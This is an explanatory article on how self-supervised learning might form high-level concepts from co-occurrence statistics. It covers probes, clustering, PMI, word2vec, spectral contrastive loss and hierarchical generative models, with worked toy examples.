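# Can self-supervised learning build high-level concepts from raw co-occurrence, without human labels?

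## What does it mean to learn a concept without labels?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network to predict or match answers that come from the data itself. A language model that guesses the next word of a sentence learns this way, because the sentence already contains the answer. So does an image model that fills in a covered part of a photograph. Supervised learning, the older practice, depends on labels, which are human judgments attached to training examples, such as the name of the object in a picture or an outline around it. Labels cost money, and somebody has to decide in advance which categories exist.

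Without labels, a network has to rely on co-occurrence, meaning that some things appear together in the same image, moment or stretch of text more often, or less often, than chance predicts. Wet noses appear with floppy ears, and waves with sand. A high-level concept is a learned grouping (an object, a category, a type of scene) that stays the same while the pixels or words change. Researchers don't yet know to what extent a network can learn such concepts from these regularities.

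### One photograph, three kinds of training

In supervised training, an annotator labels each image with an entry from a fixed list. The network scores every entry, and training adjusts its internal weights to raise the score of the annotator's choice. If the annotator labels a photograph of a dog on a beach "dog", the beach plays no part in the target. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained on several image collections labeled this way, including the standard version of ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and a private Google set, with 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

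Weakly supervised training uses signals that people made for purposes other than labeling. The same photograph might sit on a web page above the words "Bella's first day at the sea". That caption doesn't contain the word "dog", but across billions of pictures, captions provide a lot of information about what the pictures contain, and a network can learn to match each picture with its caption. Two recent models of this kind, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs, according to *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), Meta's report on a self-supervised image model.

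In self-supervised training, the network gets only the pixels. It might be trained to produce similar descriptions of two crops of the photograph, one showing the dog's head against wet sand and the other its hind legs and a wave, or to predict what lies under covered squares. According to Siméoni and colleagues, the network learns from "the natural co-occurrences of patterns in images". Even without labels, people still choose which photographs the network trains on.

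### From pixels to representations

In each case, the network produces a representation, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that it assigns to an input or to part of one. The individual numbers have no names. The important thing is how the vectors lie relative to one another. A common measure of this is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A model "groups" dogs when its vectors for dogs lie closer to each other than to its vectors for other things.

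Many current image models are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced and trained with labels, though it does not require them. The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. In the original design, these position vectors start out with no information about the layout of the image, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

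A stack of layers then updates every patch's vector using a weighted mixture of all the others. By the last layer, the vector for the patch on the dog's ear also depends on the muzzle, the collar and the sand. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch but passes through the same layers. Its final state represents the whole image, so researchers can study that vector as well as the vector for each patch. The backbone is the main network that researchers keep after training, and it is called frozen when they use it without changing its weights further.

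### What would count as having the concept

A model with a concept of dogs should ignore irrelevant changes, such as the dog turning its head, a cloud dimming the light, or someone redrawing the scene in pencil. Researchers test this by fitting a classifier to ImageNet photographs and then trying it on sketches of the same classes. In a comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, accuracy drops from 88.4% on photographs to 71.3% on sketches with DINOv3, and from 84.8% to 49.5% with Franca, another self-supervised model. The gap between the two models grows from less than four points on photographs to nearly 22 on sketches, which suggests that a good score on photographs can depend heavily on photographic appearance. People decide which changes are irrelevant, however, and an archivist sorting pictures by medium would want sketches kept apart from photographs.

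The model should also group the right things together. Within one picture, it should group the patches on an animal's ear, flank and tail, but leave out the sand between its legs. Across pictures, it should group a terrier with a greyhound, and the terrier's ear with the greyhound's ear. The SPair benchmark measures how well parts can be matched across pictures. The tester starts from a marked point on one object and uses patch vectors to find the corresponding point on another object of the same class. With DINOv3, 58.7% of the matches land within the permitted distance, compared with 23.1% for the Perception Encoder.

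Human categories also nest, since a terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal. A model can recognise each class well but miss this hierarchy. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that a vision transformer trained as a classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. After they retrained the model to imitate human similarity judgments, its representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals.

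### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model learned dogs without labels" can mean that the model's vectors contain enough information for a classifier trained on labelled dogs to recognize dogs. The classifier finds a direction in the vector space that separates dogs from everything else. But a space with thousands of dimensions has a vast number of directions, and without labels nobody would know which one to use.

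The sentence can also mean that the groups form without labels. In that case, the vectors for dogs already form a cluster separate from the other vectors, and a procedure that never sees a label can identify that cluster.

Learning a concept without labels can also mean that the learned groups are the ones people use. A group can reflect real patterns in the data and still not match a category such as "dog". For example, a model might group every sunny beach scene in a collection, putting dogs, parasols and toddlers together because they do occur together.

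### How researchers measure each claim

The usual test for readable information is the linear probe. The tester freezes the backbone and trains a simple classifier on its vectors. For a vector z, the classifier gives each class c the score w·z + b, with a separate w and b for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. This classifier can draw only flat boundaries, so it succeeds only if such boundaries can separate the classes in the backbone's vectors. On ImageNet, Siméoni and colleagues report 88.4% for DINOv3, 89.1% for SigLIP 2 and 89.3% for the Perception Encoder. They also list 89.5% for a very large model trained with labels, under a slightly different protocol. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The first claim is therefore well supported for ImageNet's categories. But training the probe uses a lot of human information. DINOv3's image vector has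 4,096 entries, so a probe for 1,000 classes has about four million weights, which the tester fits to ImageNet's labelled training images.

A nearest-neighbour test requires no fitting. It labels each new picture by a vote among the k labelled pictures whose vectors lie closest. This is more demanding than a linear probe, because a probe can learn to ignore unhelpful entries in the vectors, while the nearest-neighbour test uses the model's distances unchanged. The two tests can rank models differently. In a shorter training run, Siméoni and colleagues compared raw web images with a subset selected by automatic clustering. Training on the selected images gave a higher score on the linear probe (85.4% to 84.8%), but training on the raw images gave a higher score on the nearest-neighbour test (80.1% to 79.4%). The gaps are small, but they are a reason not to rank models by a single score.

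Clustering is a closer test of the claim that groups form by themselves. An algorithm such as k-means receives the vectors and a number k, places k centre points, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. The tester uses human labels only afterwards, to match each cluster to a class and count the agreements. If one cluster has 45 dogs and 10 cats and the other has 5 dogs and 40 cats, the accuracy is (45 + 40)/100, or 85%. The adjusted Rand index doesn't require matching clusters to classes. It counts how often two groupings agree on whether two items belong together, then corrects for chance, so that identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0.

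For objects inside a picture, researchers compare the model's masks with the true ones. A mask is the set of pixels assigned to one object or region. The standard score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. If the model marks 80 pixels as dog, the true mask has 100, and the two share 60, the union is 80 + 100 − 60 = 120 and the score is 60/120 = 0.5. The average over classes is called mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Object-discovery tests often use a coarser score, CorLoc, which is the percentage of images in which the predicted box and a true object's box have an intersection over union above 0.5.

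A model can evidently hold readable information about what a picture contains even when its patches do not group into objects, which is a good reason to keep the claims apart. Siméoni and colleagues ran an algorithm that splits a picture into object and background using only the similarities between patch vectors. On VOC 2007, its CorLoc score was 66.1 with DINOv3 and 14.2 with the Perception Encoder, even though the Perception Encoder does slightly better on the linear probe. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the probe uses the vector for the whole image and object discovery uses the patch vectors.

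Testing the last claim requires data on how people group things. In the odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others, so chance level is one third. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million such judgments, collected online from 12,340 people. The pictures come from THINGS, a set of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 everyday object concepts, such as dog and car. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* lists 27 broader categories above these, such as animals and vehicles. With one picture per concept there are 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgments cover only a small fraction of them.

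A network can take the same test. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) calculates the network's choice by taking the dot product of the vectors for each of the three possible pairs of pictures. The pair with the largest value counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

People disagree about many triplets, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. Hebart and colleagues estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, at about 68% across people. When the same person saw a triplet again, they made the same choice 86% of the time, but this probably overestimates consistency because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. A model that matches 51% of human choices is about halfway between chance and the 68% ceiling.

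Muttenthaler and colleagues added Levels, a set of triplets that separates broad distinctions, fine distinctions within a category, and the boundaries between classes. On the broad distinctions, where the highest achievable agreement is 61.92%, a vision transformer trained on human class labels agreed with people 36.09% of the time, hardly better than chance. Class labels mark a dog, a fish and a teapot as different things without indicating that the dog is more like the fish than the teapot, so even supervised training does not guarantee that a network learns the groups people use.

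Nearly all of these measures rely on human judgments, which enter at different points.

| Measure | Where human judgments enter | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Training the classifier, then scoring it | Labels can read the information out |
| Nearest-neighbour test | The vote, then the scoring | The same, with distances left as they are |
| Clustering | The scoring, and often the choice of k | Groups form without labels and match the chosen classes |
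| Mask overlap | The true outlines or boxes | The model's regions match objects as people draw them |
| Odd-one-out test | The choices that the model has to match | The groups resemble the ones people use |

This makes a low clustering score hard to interpret. The model may have formed no groups, or it may have formed stable groups that have no label in the test set.

### Words and the company they keep

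The idea that meaning can come from co-occurrence is older than self-supervised neural networks. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined a word's environment as the other elements that occur with it, each in its position, and its distribution as the sum of its environments. He proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, as one collects more text, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same sentences, whereas "lawyer" is missing from many of them. The similarity comes from shared contexts, so the two words rarely need to appear side by side. Harris thought that distributions could give a rough measure of differences in meaning without fully defining any word. The British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022),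 in *What company do words keep?*, argue that the two men's theories diverge, although textbooks usually cite them together. Harris's theory stays within linguistic form, while Firth's also includes the cultural and situational setting.

Psychologists later found a related ability in infants. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of unbroken speech made of invented three-syllable words. The only cue to where a word ended was how reliably one syllable followed another. Afterwards, the infants could tell the words from sequences that straddled a word boundary. They had found the units without anyone pointing them out, although the units were strings of sound with no meaning yet.

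## How can counts of what occurs together produce a category?

A learning algorithm can start from the same kind of evidence as those infants. It has to measure which things occur together more often than they would by chance, then use those measurements to form groups. With four items, both steps can be done by hand.

### Measuring association

Suppose someone takes two random crops from each of 40 photographs and records whether each crop shows a fork, a plate, a boat or a wave. In this table, rows stand for the first crop and columns for the second.

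| | Fork | Plate | Boat | Wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Plate | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Wave | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

A fork appears in 10 of the 40 first crops and a plate in 10 of the 40 second crops. If the two crops were unrelated, a fork would be followed by a plate in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the photographs, or 2.5 of them. This happens in 3 photographs, 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. A fork is followed by a boat in one photograph, 0.4 times as often as expected by chance.

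Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Pointwise mutual information is log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))], where P(x, y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. With natural logarithms, partners score log 1.2 = 0.18 and items from different groups score log 0.4 = −0.92. A score of zero means that x and y occur together as often as they would by chance. Dividing by the separate probabilities matters because raw counts favour common items. In English text, "the" appears next to "fork" far more often than "plate" does, but it also appears next to almost every other noun. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced the measure to language processing in 1990.

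### What word2vec learns from neighbouring words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a program that learns a vector for every word in a body of text. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that its most popular training method arrives at PMI, although the program never calculates it.

The method gives each word two vectors, a word vector **w** for when the word is in focus and a context vector **c** for when it is a neighbour of the word in focus. For each real pair of word and neighbour in the text, training adds k fake pairs in which the neighbour is a random word drawn according to its frequency. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−**w**·**c**)), and training adjusts the vectors to improve these estimates.

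Consider one particular word and neighbour. The text contains some number of real pairs, n(w, c). The random draws produce, on average, k · n(w) · n(c) / N fake ones, where n(w) and n(c) count each word's appearances and N is the total number of real pairs. The best possible estimate is the real share, real/(real + fake). The formula gives that value when e^(**w**·**c**) equals real/fake, and taking logarithms leaves

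**w** · **c** = PMI(w, c) − log k

With the counts in the table and k = 1, fork and plate have 3 real pairs and an average of 2.5 fake ones, so their dot product settles at log 1.2. Multiplying all the word vectors by all the context vectors therefore gives the whole matrix of PMI values, shifted by log k. In this sense, word2vec factorises that matrix without explicitly constructing it.

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to be set independently of the others, but in practice they have too few. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 5 and 100 dimensions, its training score was 39.3% away from the theoretical optimum, and with 1,000 dimensions it was still 7.1% away. Frequent pairs count more toward the training score, so most of the inaccuracy is in rare pairs. But the shortage of dimensions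 also produces groups.

### How a shortage of dimensions makes groups

Dividing every count in the four-item table by its row total gives a matrix in which the fork's row is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of values, one per item, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If the table items have the value 1 and the sea items −1, the fork's row gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the other rows also give 0.6 times their own item's value, so the eigenvalue is 0.6. The matrix has four such patterns.

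| Fork, plate, boat, wave | Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.6 | Table from sea |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | Fork from plate |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.2 | Boat from wave |

The best two-dimensional summary of the matrix keeps the two patterns with the largest eigenvalues. After scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue, fork and plate both have the vector (0.50, 0.39), while boat and wave both have (0.50, −0.39). The dot product of fork and boat is 0.1, the same as their entry in the matrix. The entries for fork with plate and fork with itself are 0.3 and 0.5, but with only two dimensions, the summary replaces both with their average, 0.4.

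Two dimensions can therefore separate table from sea but not fork from plate. Fork and plate form a category because the difference between them is too small for two dimensions to capture. Four dimensions do capture it, so how coarse the groups are depends partly on how many dimensions the designer allows.

Word vectors follow nearly the same rule. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier proof that models like word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix very close to PMI. Its entries are

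M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

which gives 0.18 for fork and plate and −0.86 for fork and boat, against PMI values of 0.18 and −0.92. The strongest pattern in this matrix is again table against sea. In related work, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, factorise the ratio P(i, j)/P(i)P(j) itself and find that the leading eigenvectors correspond to attributes of words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that predict the next word, with concepts emerging as principal components of the training statistics.

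The exact results are for simple word-embedding models. Karkada and colleagues find matching geometry in large language models, but those models also change a word's vector according to its sentence. For example, the vector for "May" moves closer to its place among the months when the surrounding words make clear that it is a month, a shift that a fixed table of pair counts cannot produce.

### From words to pixels

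Counting works for words because the same words recur. A patch of a photograph almost never recurs pixel for pixel, so a table of patch counts would be mostly zeros. In *Learning visual groups from co-occurrences in space and time*, Isola, Zoran and colleagues (2015) instead trained a neural network to predict whether two patches, each 17 pixels across, came from adjacent places in one image. Half of the 500,000 training pairs were adjacent, and half came from random places across the image collection. By Bayes' rule, the network's estimate rises with the ratio of how often two patches appear side by side to how often they would do so by chance, which is the ratio inside PMI. The design resembles that of word2vec, which also learns to tell real pairs from random ones.

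The researchers then asked whether adjacency was a good stand-in for belonging to the same object. They tested the network only on adjacent patches, so that it could not succeed just by recognising neighbours, and compared its estimates with human outlines of objects. They measured average precision, which is 1 when every same-object pair ranks above every other pair and about 0.5 for random guessing on a balanced test. The network scored 0.80, and a second network trained directly on the human outlines scored 0.85.

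The network achieved this small gap mostly by learning that neighbouring patches share colours. A plain comparison of the two patches' colour histograms also scored 0.80. When the researchers removed the colour from one patch of each adjacent pair, the network's average estimate fell from 0.819 to 0.382, while rotating the patch by 90 degrees hardly changed it. The shared colours are a real regularity and useful for finding outlines, but learning them is a long way from learning the category "dog".

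Isola and colleagues used the same method on larger units. For films, they trained a network to predict whether two frames were 3 to 10 seconds apart, then tested whether it could tell that two frames belonged to the same DVD chapter. It scored 0.67, only slightly above the 0.64 of colour histograms. For photographs, they trained a network to predict whether two pictures were taken within 11 metres of each other, then tested whether it could tell that two pictures showed the same type of place, such as a coast or a highway. It scored 0.79. Colour histograms scored only 0.62 here because the light and the season change from one tourist's photograph to the next. Removing colour barely affected the network. What a network learns from co-occurrence therefore depends on which things the designer counts as occurring together.

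The researchers grouped the patches, frames or photographs by treating each one as a node in a graph and using the network's estimate as the strength of each link. They then applied spectral clustering, which takes the leading eigenvectors of the link matrix and runs k-means on the resulting coordinates. For patches, this produced candidate object regions about as good as those from supervised methods of the time, for up to 100 candidates per image. When the photographs were split into eight clusters, 59% of them belonged to the most common place type in their cluster, a measure called purity.

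### One loss for counting and clustering

Isola and colleagues had to learn the links before clustering them. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single training objective can do both. It starts with a graph whose nodes are views, the altered or partial versions of pictures used in training, such as crops. The weight of the link between two views is the probability of drawing both from the same original picture. Two views drawn this way are a positive pair, and training pushes their representations towards each other.

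Nobody could write this graph down, since it contains every possible crop of every possible picture. Instead, a network f assigns each view a vector, and training minimises

L = −2 · E[ f(x) · f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x) · f(x⁻))² ]

Here E means the average over many draws, x and x⁺ are a positive pair, and x⁻ is a view drawn independently of x. This is the spectral contrastive loss. It comes from finding vectors whose dot products best reproduce the normalised link matrix. The squared error of that approximation expands into a constant plus the two terms of the loss. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation with k dimensions uses the k leading eigenvectors. A network that minimises the loss has therefore recovered them, up to a rotation and a rescaling of each view's vector.

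Suppose each of the four items stands for all the crops that show it. If the network gives everything the same vector, a failure known as collapse, the loss can go no lower than −1. Grouping fork with plate and boat with wave lowers it to −1.36. The wrong grouping, fork with boat and plate with wave, gets no lower than −1.04. Keeping all four items apart, which takes four dimensions, reaches −1.44, so separating table from sea accounts for most of the possible improvement over collapse. In the two-group solution, the dot product is 0.4 between fork and boat and 1.6 between fork and plate. The 1.6 is the average of the fork and plate's ratio to chance, 1.2, and the fork's ratio with itself, 2. The loss thus works on the ratio to chance, as word2vec does, but without the logarithm.

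Two photographs of different French bulldogs have almost no chance of producing the same crop, so they aren't strongly linked. In *Understanding Deep Learning with Unlabeled Data*, HaoChen (2022) argues that they are still grouped together because the full population of bulldog pictures contains a path of intermediate images, each strongly linked to the next. Spectral clustering groups images connected by such paths, even if the images at the two ends share no link. No comparable path of strong links connects a bulldog to a cruise ship.

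The loss also works in practice. HaoChen reports 66.97% on the ImageNet linear probe after 100 passes through the training images. Two established self-supervised methods trained for as long, SimCLR and SimSiam, score 66.5% and 68.1%. These results don't prove that the established methods succeed for the same reason. However, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Contrastive Learning is Spectral Clustering on Similarity Graph* that InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, is also equivalent to spectral clustering on a graph of similarities.

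### When the clusters match the classes

Earlier proofs assumed that the two views in a positive pair are independent once the class is known. Two crops of one photograph of a dog violate this, because they share the same dog in the same light. HaoChen and colleagues dropped the assumption and bounded the error of a linear probe by α/ρ², up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The quantity α is the error of the best possible guess at a picture's label from a single view. If each of the 40 photographs is labeled "table" or "sea", α is 0.1, because a fifth of them mix the two and one of the two crops from each mixed photograph suggests the wrong label. The quantity ρ measures how firmly the clusters hold together. It is large when cutting the graph into more pieces than it naturally has would sever a large share of some piece's links. Separating table from sea severs 2 in every 10 links on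 each side. Cutting the graph into three pieces would leave some item on its own, severing 5 of that item's 10 links.

The guarantee also requires that the representation have at least twice as many dimensions as there are classes, that the network be flexible enough to achieve the minimum loss, and that training reach that minimum. The basic version of the theorem assumes access to the whole population of images rather than a sample.

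The theorem assumes that the classes line up with the clusters, which depends on the data, the choice of views and how people named the classes. With the two-dimensional vectors above, a probe can identify "table" but not "fork", because fork and plate have identical vectors. The theorem also concerns a probe that receives labels. HaoChen notes that the class "dog" may consist of many separate clusters, perhaps one per breed, which a probe can combine. The probe can then identify dogs even though they did not form a single group without labels.

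The argument also depends on overlap between views of different photographs, meaning that some crops could have come from more than one photograph. If every crop could come from only one, the graph would split into a separate piece for each photograph, and the counts would not connect photographs of two different dogs. A network might still give the two dogs similar vectors, because networks tend to treat similar pixels similarly. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) reports that later theorists explain visual learning as an interaction between overlapping views and such built-in tendencies of the architecture. On this account, co-occurrence explains only part of the grouping, and the graph alone cannot show how large that part is.

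### Fork and plate, or fork and spoon

The four items formed the group "things at a table". Fork and plate have a context relation, meaning they are found together, while fork and spoon have a kind relation, meaning they are the same sort of thing. Most names for objects refer to kinds, so a learner that only grouped things found together would build the wrong categories for many purposes.

Direct co-occurrence builds wholes out of parts. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Aubret, Teulière and Triesch, 2025) gives the example of an elephant's trunk and tusk, which appear in the same pictures and together indicate an elephant. The same process groups whole objects into scenes.

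Recognising that two words name the same kind of thing requires comparing the contexts they appear in. If a text always pairs one piece of cutlery with one piece of crockery, for example, "fork" never appears next to "spoon". We can still compare their contexts using a table in which each row counts one word's neighbours.

| | Fork | Spoon | Plate | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
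| Spoon | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Plate | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Single entries give the context relation, which is 4 for fork and plate and 0 for fork and spoon. Comparing whole rows reverses the result. Fork and spoon have identical rows, with a cosine similarity of 1, while the rows for fork and plate have a similarity of 0. Harris's oculist and eye-doctor are alike in the same way, because they share contexts.

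Word2vec can capture both which words occur together and which words have similar contexts, because it gives each word a word vector and a context vector. The word vectors of "fork" and "spoon" both have to match the context vectors of "plate" and "bowl", which pushes the two word vectors towards each other even though "fork" and "spoon" never occur together. To find similar words, researchers usually compare word vectors with each other and ignore the context vectors. Levy and Goldberg call it intuitive that words with similar contexts should get similar vectors, but they knew of no formal proof that the training method guarantees this.

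The best evidence that shared contexts can produce a category comes from the months of the year. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the months form a circle in calendar order, and this circle can form without counts of how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from the co-occurrence matrix for a vocabulary of 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from what remained. The months, excluding "May", which was left out of the comparison, still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted values.

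The information survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so each month's co-occurrences with such words record its place in the year many times over. In the researchers' model, the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes them. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The experiment tests how the months are arranged relative to one another, but not whether they form a group separate from "ski" and "beach", which would be a stricter test of a category. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics from circles to other symmetries in word counts.

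In ordinary text, direct co-occurrence counts carry more information about kinds than the cutlery table suggests, because people compare, list and define things of the same sort. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how close words are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by what is a kind of what. On average, closer words co-occur directly more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". From this tendency they derive vectors whose leading directions separate broad categories before finer ones.

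Photographs offer less help of this type. Suppose four pictures pair a fork or a spoon with a plate or a bowl, and each random crop shows one of the two objects with equal probability. The fork's row is then 0.5 for itself, 0 for the spoon and 0.25 each for the plate and the bowl. The pattern that separates fork from spoon has an eigenvalue of 0.5, but the pattern that separates cutlery from crockery has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so training with the spectral contrastive loss would gain nothing from learning "cutlery". This loss gives each view only one vector, so it cannot match fork and spoon to the same neighbours while keeping both apart from the plate, as word2vec does.

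The calculation treats forks and spoons as unrelated symbols, but real pictures of them are related. A tight crop of a steel handle could come from a picture of either, so it links pictures of forks to pictures of spoons.

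## How can small patterns combine into larger concepts?

A steel handle is part of a fork, and the handle consists of edges and highlights. The counting methods described so far group items that somebody has already chosen, such as words or crops. To get from pixels to forks, a learner has to build its own intermediate items. It can't memorise whole pictures, because they recur even less often than single patches.

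A learner could start with small patterns that recur, work out which of them are interchangeable, and treat each group as a single item in a larger pattern. To find out how much data this takes, researchers use artificial data because they know the right answer at every level.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates data from the top down. It starts with a class, such as "dog". A rule replaces the class with a short sequence of high-level features, such as a head and a body. Further rules replace the head with eyes, ears and a muzzle, and so on down to low-level features, which stand in for pixels or letters. The learner receives only these low-level features and, in supervised training, the class.

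Each symbol has several rules, and the model picks one at random every time. The researchers use the term "synonyms" for the sequences that one symbol can produce. Replacing one synonym with another changes the bottom row but nothing higher up.

Five numbers define the model: n_c classes, v symbols at each level, m rules for each symbol, s symbols produced by each rule, and L levels of rules. Each example therefore has s^L visible symbols. The researchers draw the rules at random and then fix them, but no two symbols can produce the same sequence.

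### A toy grammar with two levels

One example has two classes, dog and boat, with two rules each. A dog becomes a head followed by a tail if it faces left, or the reverse if it faces right. A boat becomes a bow and a stern, in either order. Each part then becomes one of two pairs of visible marks, written here as letters.

| Part | Its marks | Marks in the other half of the picture |
|---|---|---|
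| Head | ab or cd | ba or dc |
| Tail | ba or dc | ab or cd |
| Bow | ac or db | ca or bd |
| Stern | ca or bd | ac or db |

This grammar produces 16 pictures, such as "abba" and "cdba", all equally often. The learner is told that marks come in pairs but is given none of the names. For each pair, it records what appears in the other half of the picture. It finds only "ba" and "dc" next to "ab", each half the time, and the same is true for "cd". The learner replaces "ab" and "cd" with one new symbol because their contexts are identical, even though they share no letters and never appear in the same picture. It groups the other six pairs into three more symbols in the same way, which reduces the 16 pictures to four patterns: head–tail, tail–head, bow–stern and stern–bow.

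The next step, grouping head–tail with tail–head as "dog", can't be done by comparing contexts, because each pair now fills the whole picture. Their shared parts don't show that they belong together either, because the rules in the model are random. A grammar that put head–tail and bow–stern in one class, and tail–head and stern–bow in the other, would produce the same 16 pictures. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) make the general point in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* that unlabelled data can reveal every hidden level of the model except the top one.

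Four labelled pictures, one for each combination, would be enough for the learner to group the two kinds of dog picture together. A larger context could also be enough. If the pictures came from albums where both kinds appeared next to pictures of kennels, the learner could group them just as it grouped "ab" and "cd".

### Why higher levels need more data

The toy learner was given the exact frequencies, but a real learner has to estimate them from a sample, and chance variation can hide the differences between contexts. Each rule on the path between two symbols picks at random among m synonyms, which weakens the correlation between the symbols and makes those differences harder to detect.

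For classification, Cagnetta and colleagues worked out when the correlations become visible. Consider one sequence of s marks in one place. A class has m^L ways of filling that place, spread at random over mv possible sequences, so each sequence gets about m^L/(mv) of them. The relative differences between classes are then about the inverse square root of that number. In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and show the sequence, so the relative sampling error is about the inverse square root of that. The two are equal when

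P = n_c · m^L

Deep networks needed about as many labelled examples as the formula gives to bring their error below a tenth of that from random guessing. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight rules per symbol, three levels, and symbols grouped in pairs, the formula gives 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible ones. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible examples.

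The hierarchy alone is not enough for deep networks to learn the classes. When the researchers chose rules that made every sequence equally common in every class, the networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible examples.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, removed the labels and trained networks to predict the last token, or visible symbol, of each sequence. The strength of this token's correlation with another depends on how far up the tree their paths meet. If they meet ℓ levels up, detecting the correlation takes about v·m^(2ℓ−1) examples, where v is the number of possible symbols at the meeting point and m is the number of rules each symbol can use. The exponent is the number of rule choices involved, one where the paths meet and one on each of the two branches at every level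 below. With 32 symbols and eight rules per symbol, this is 256 examples for tokens whose paths meet one level up, 16,384 for two levels and about a million for three.

That estimate is too high for a learner that works in steps. Once the learner has replaced the tokens on one branch with the correct hidden symbols, the random choices below those symbols no longer matter, so each further level multiplies the estimate by m instead of m². In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) derived v·m^(ℓ+1), which lowers the figure for three levels to about 131,000.

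### Do networks learn the levels in order?

Favero and colleagues studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted examples and can then generate new ones from noise. They trained these models on unlabelled sequences from the Random Hierarchy Model, had each one generate 1,024 sequences, and checked which rules the sequences obeyed. The models learned the lowest rules first and the higher ones as the training set grew, at training set sizes that matched the m^(ℓ+1) prediction. Models trained on a medium amount of data produced sequences that were correct locally but not as a whole.

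Cagnetta and Wyart found the same order inside convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole input. They kept a hidden symbol fixed and redrew the rule choices underneath it. As the training set grew past the threshold for each level, the relevant representations stopped changing with those choices.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that their classifiers, which were trained with labels, learned all levels at about the same training set size rather than in this order. The label is at the top of the tree, so the lowest marks are the farthest from it and the hardest to learn. Once there is enough data to group them, there is also enough to learn every level above.

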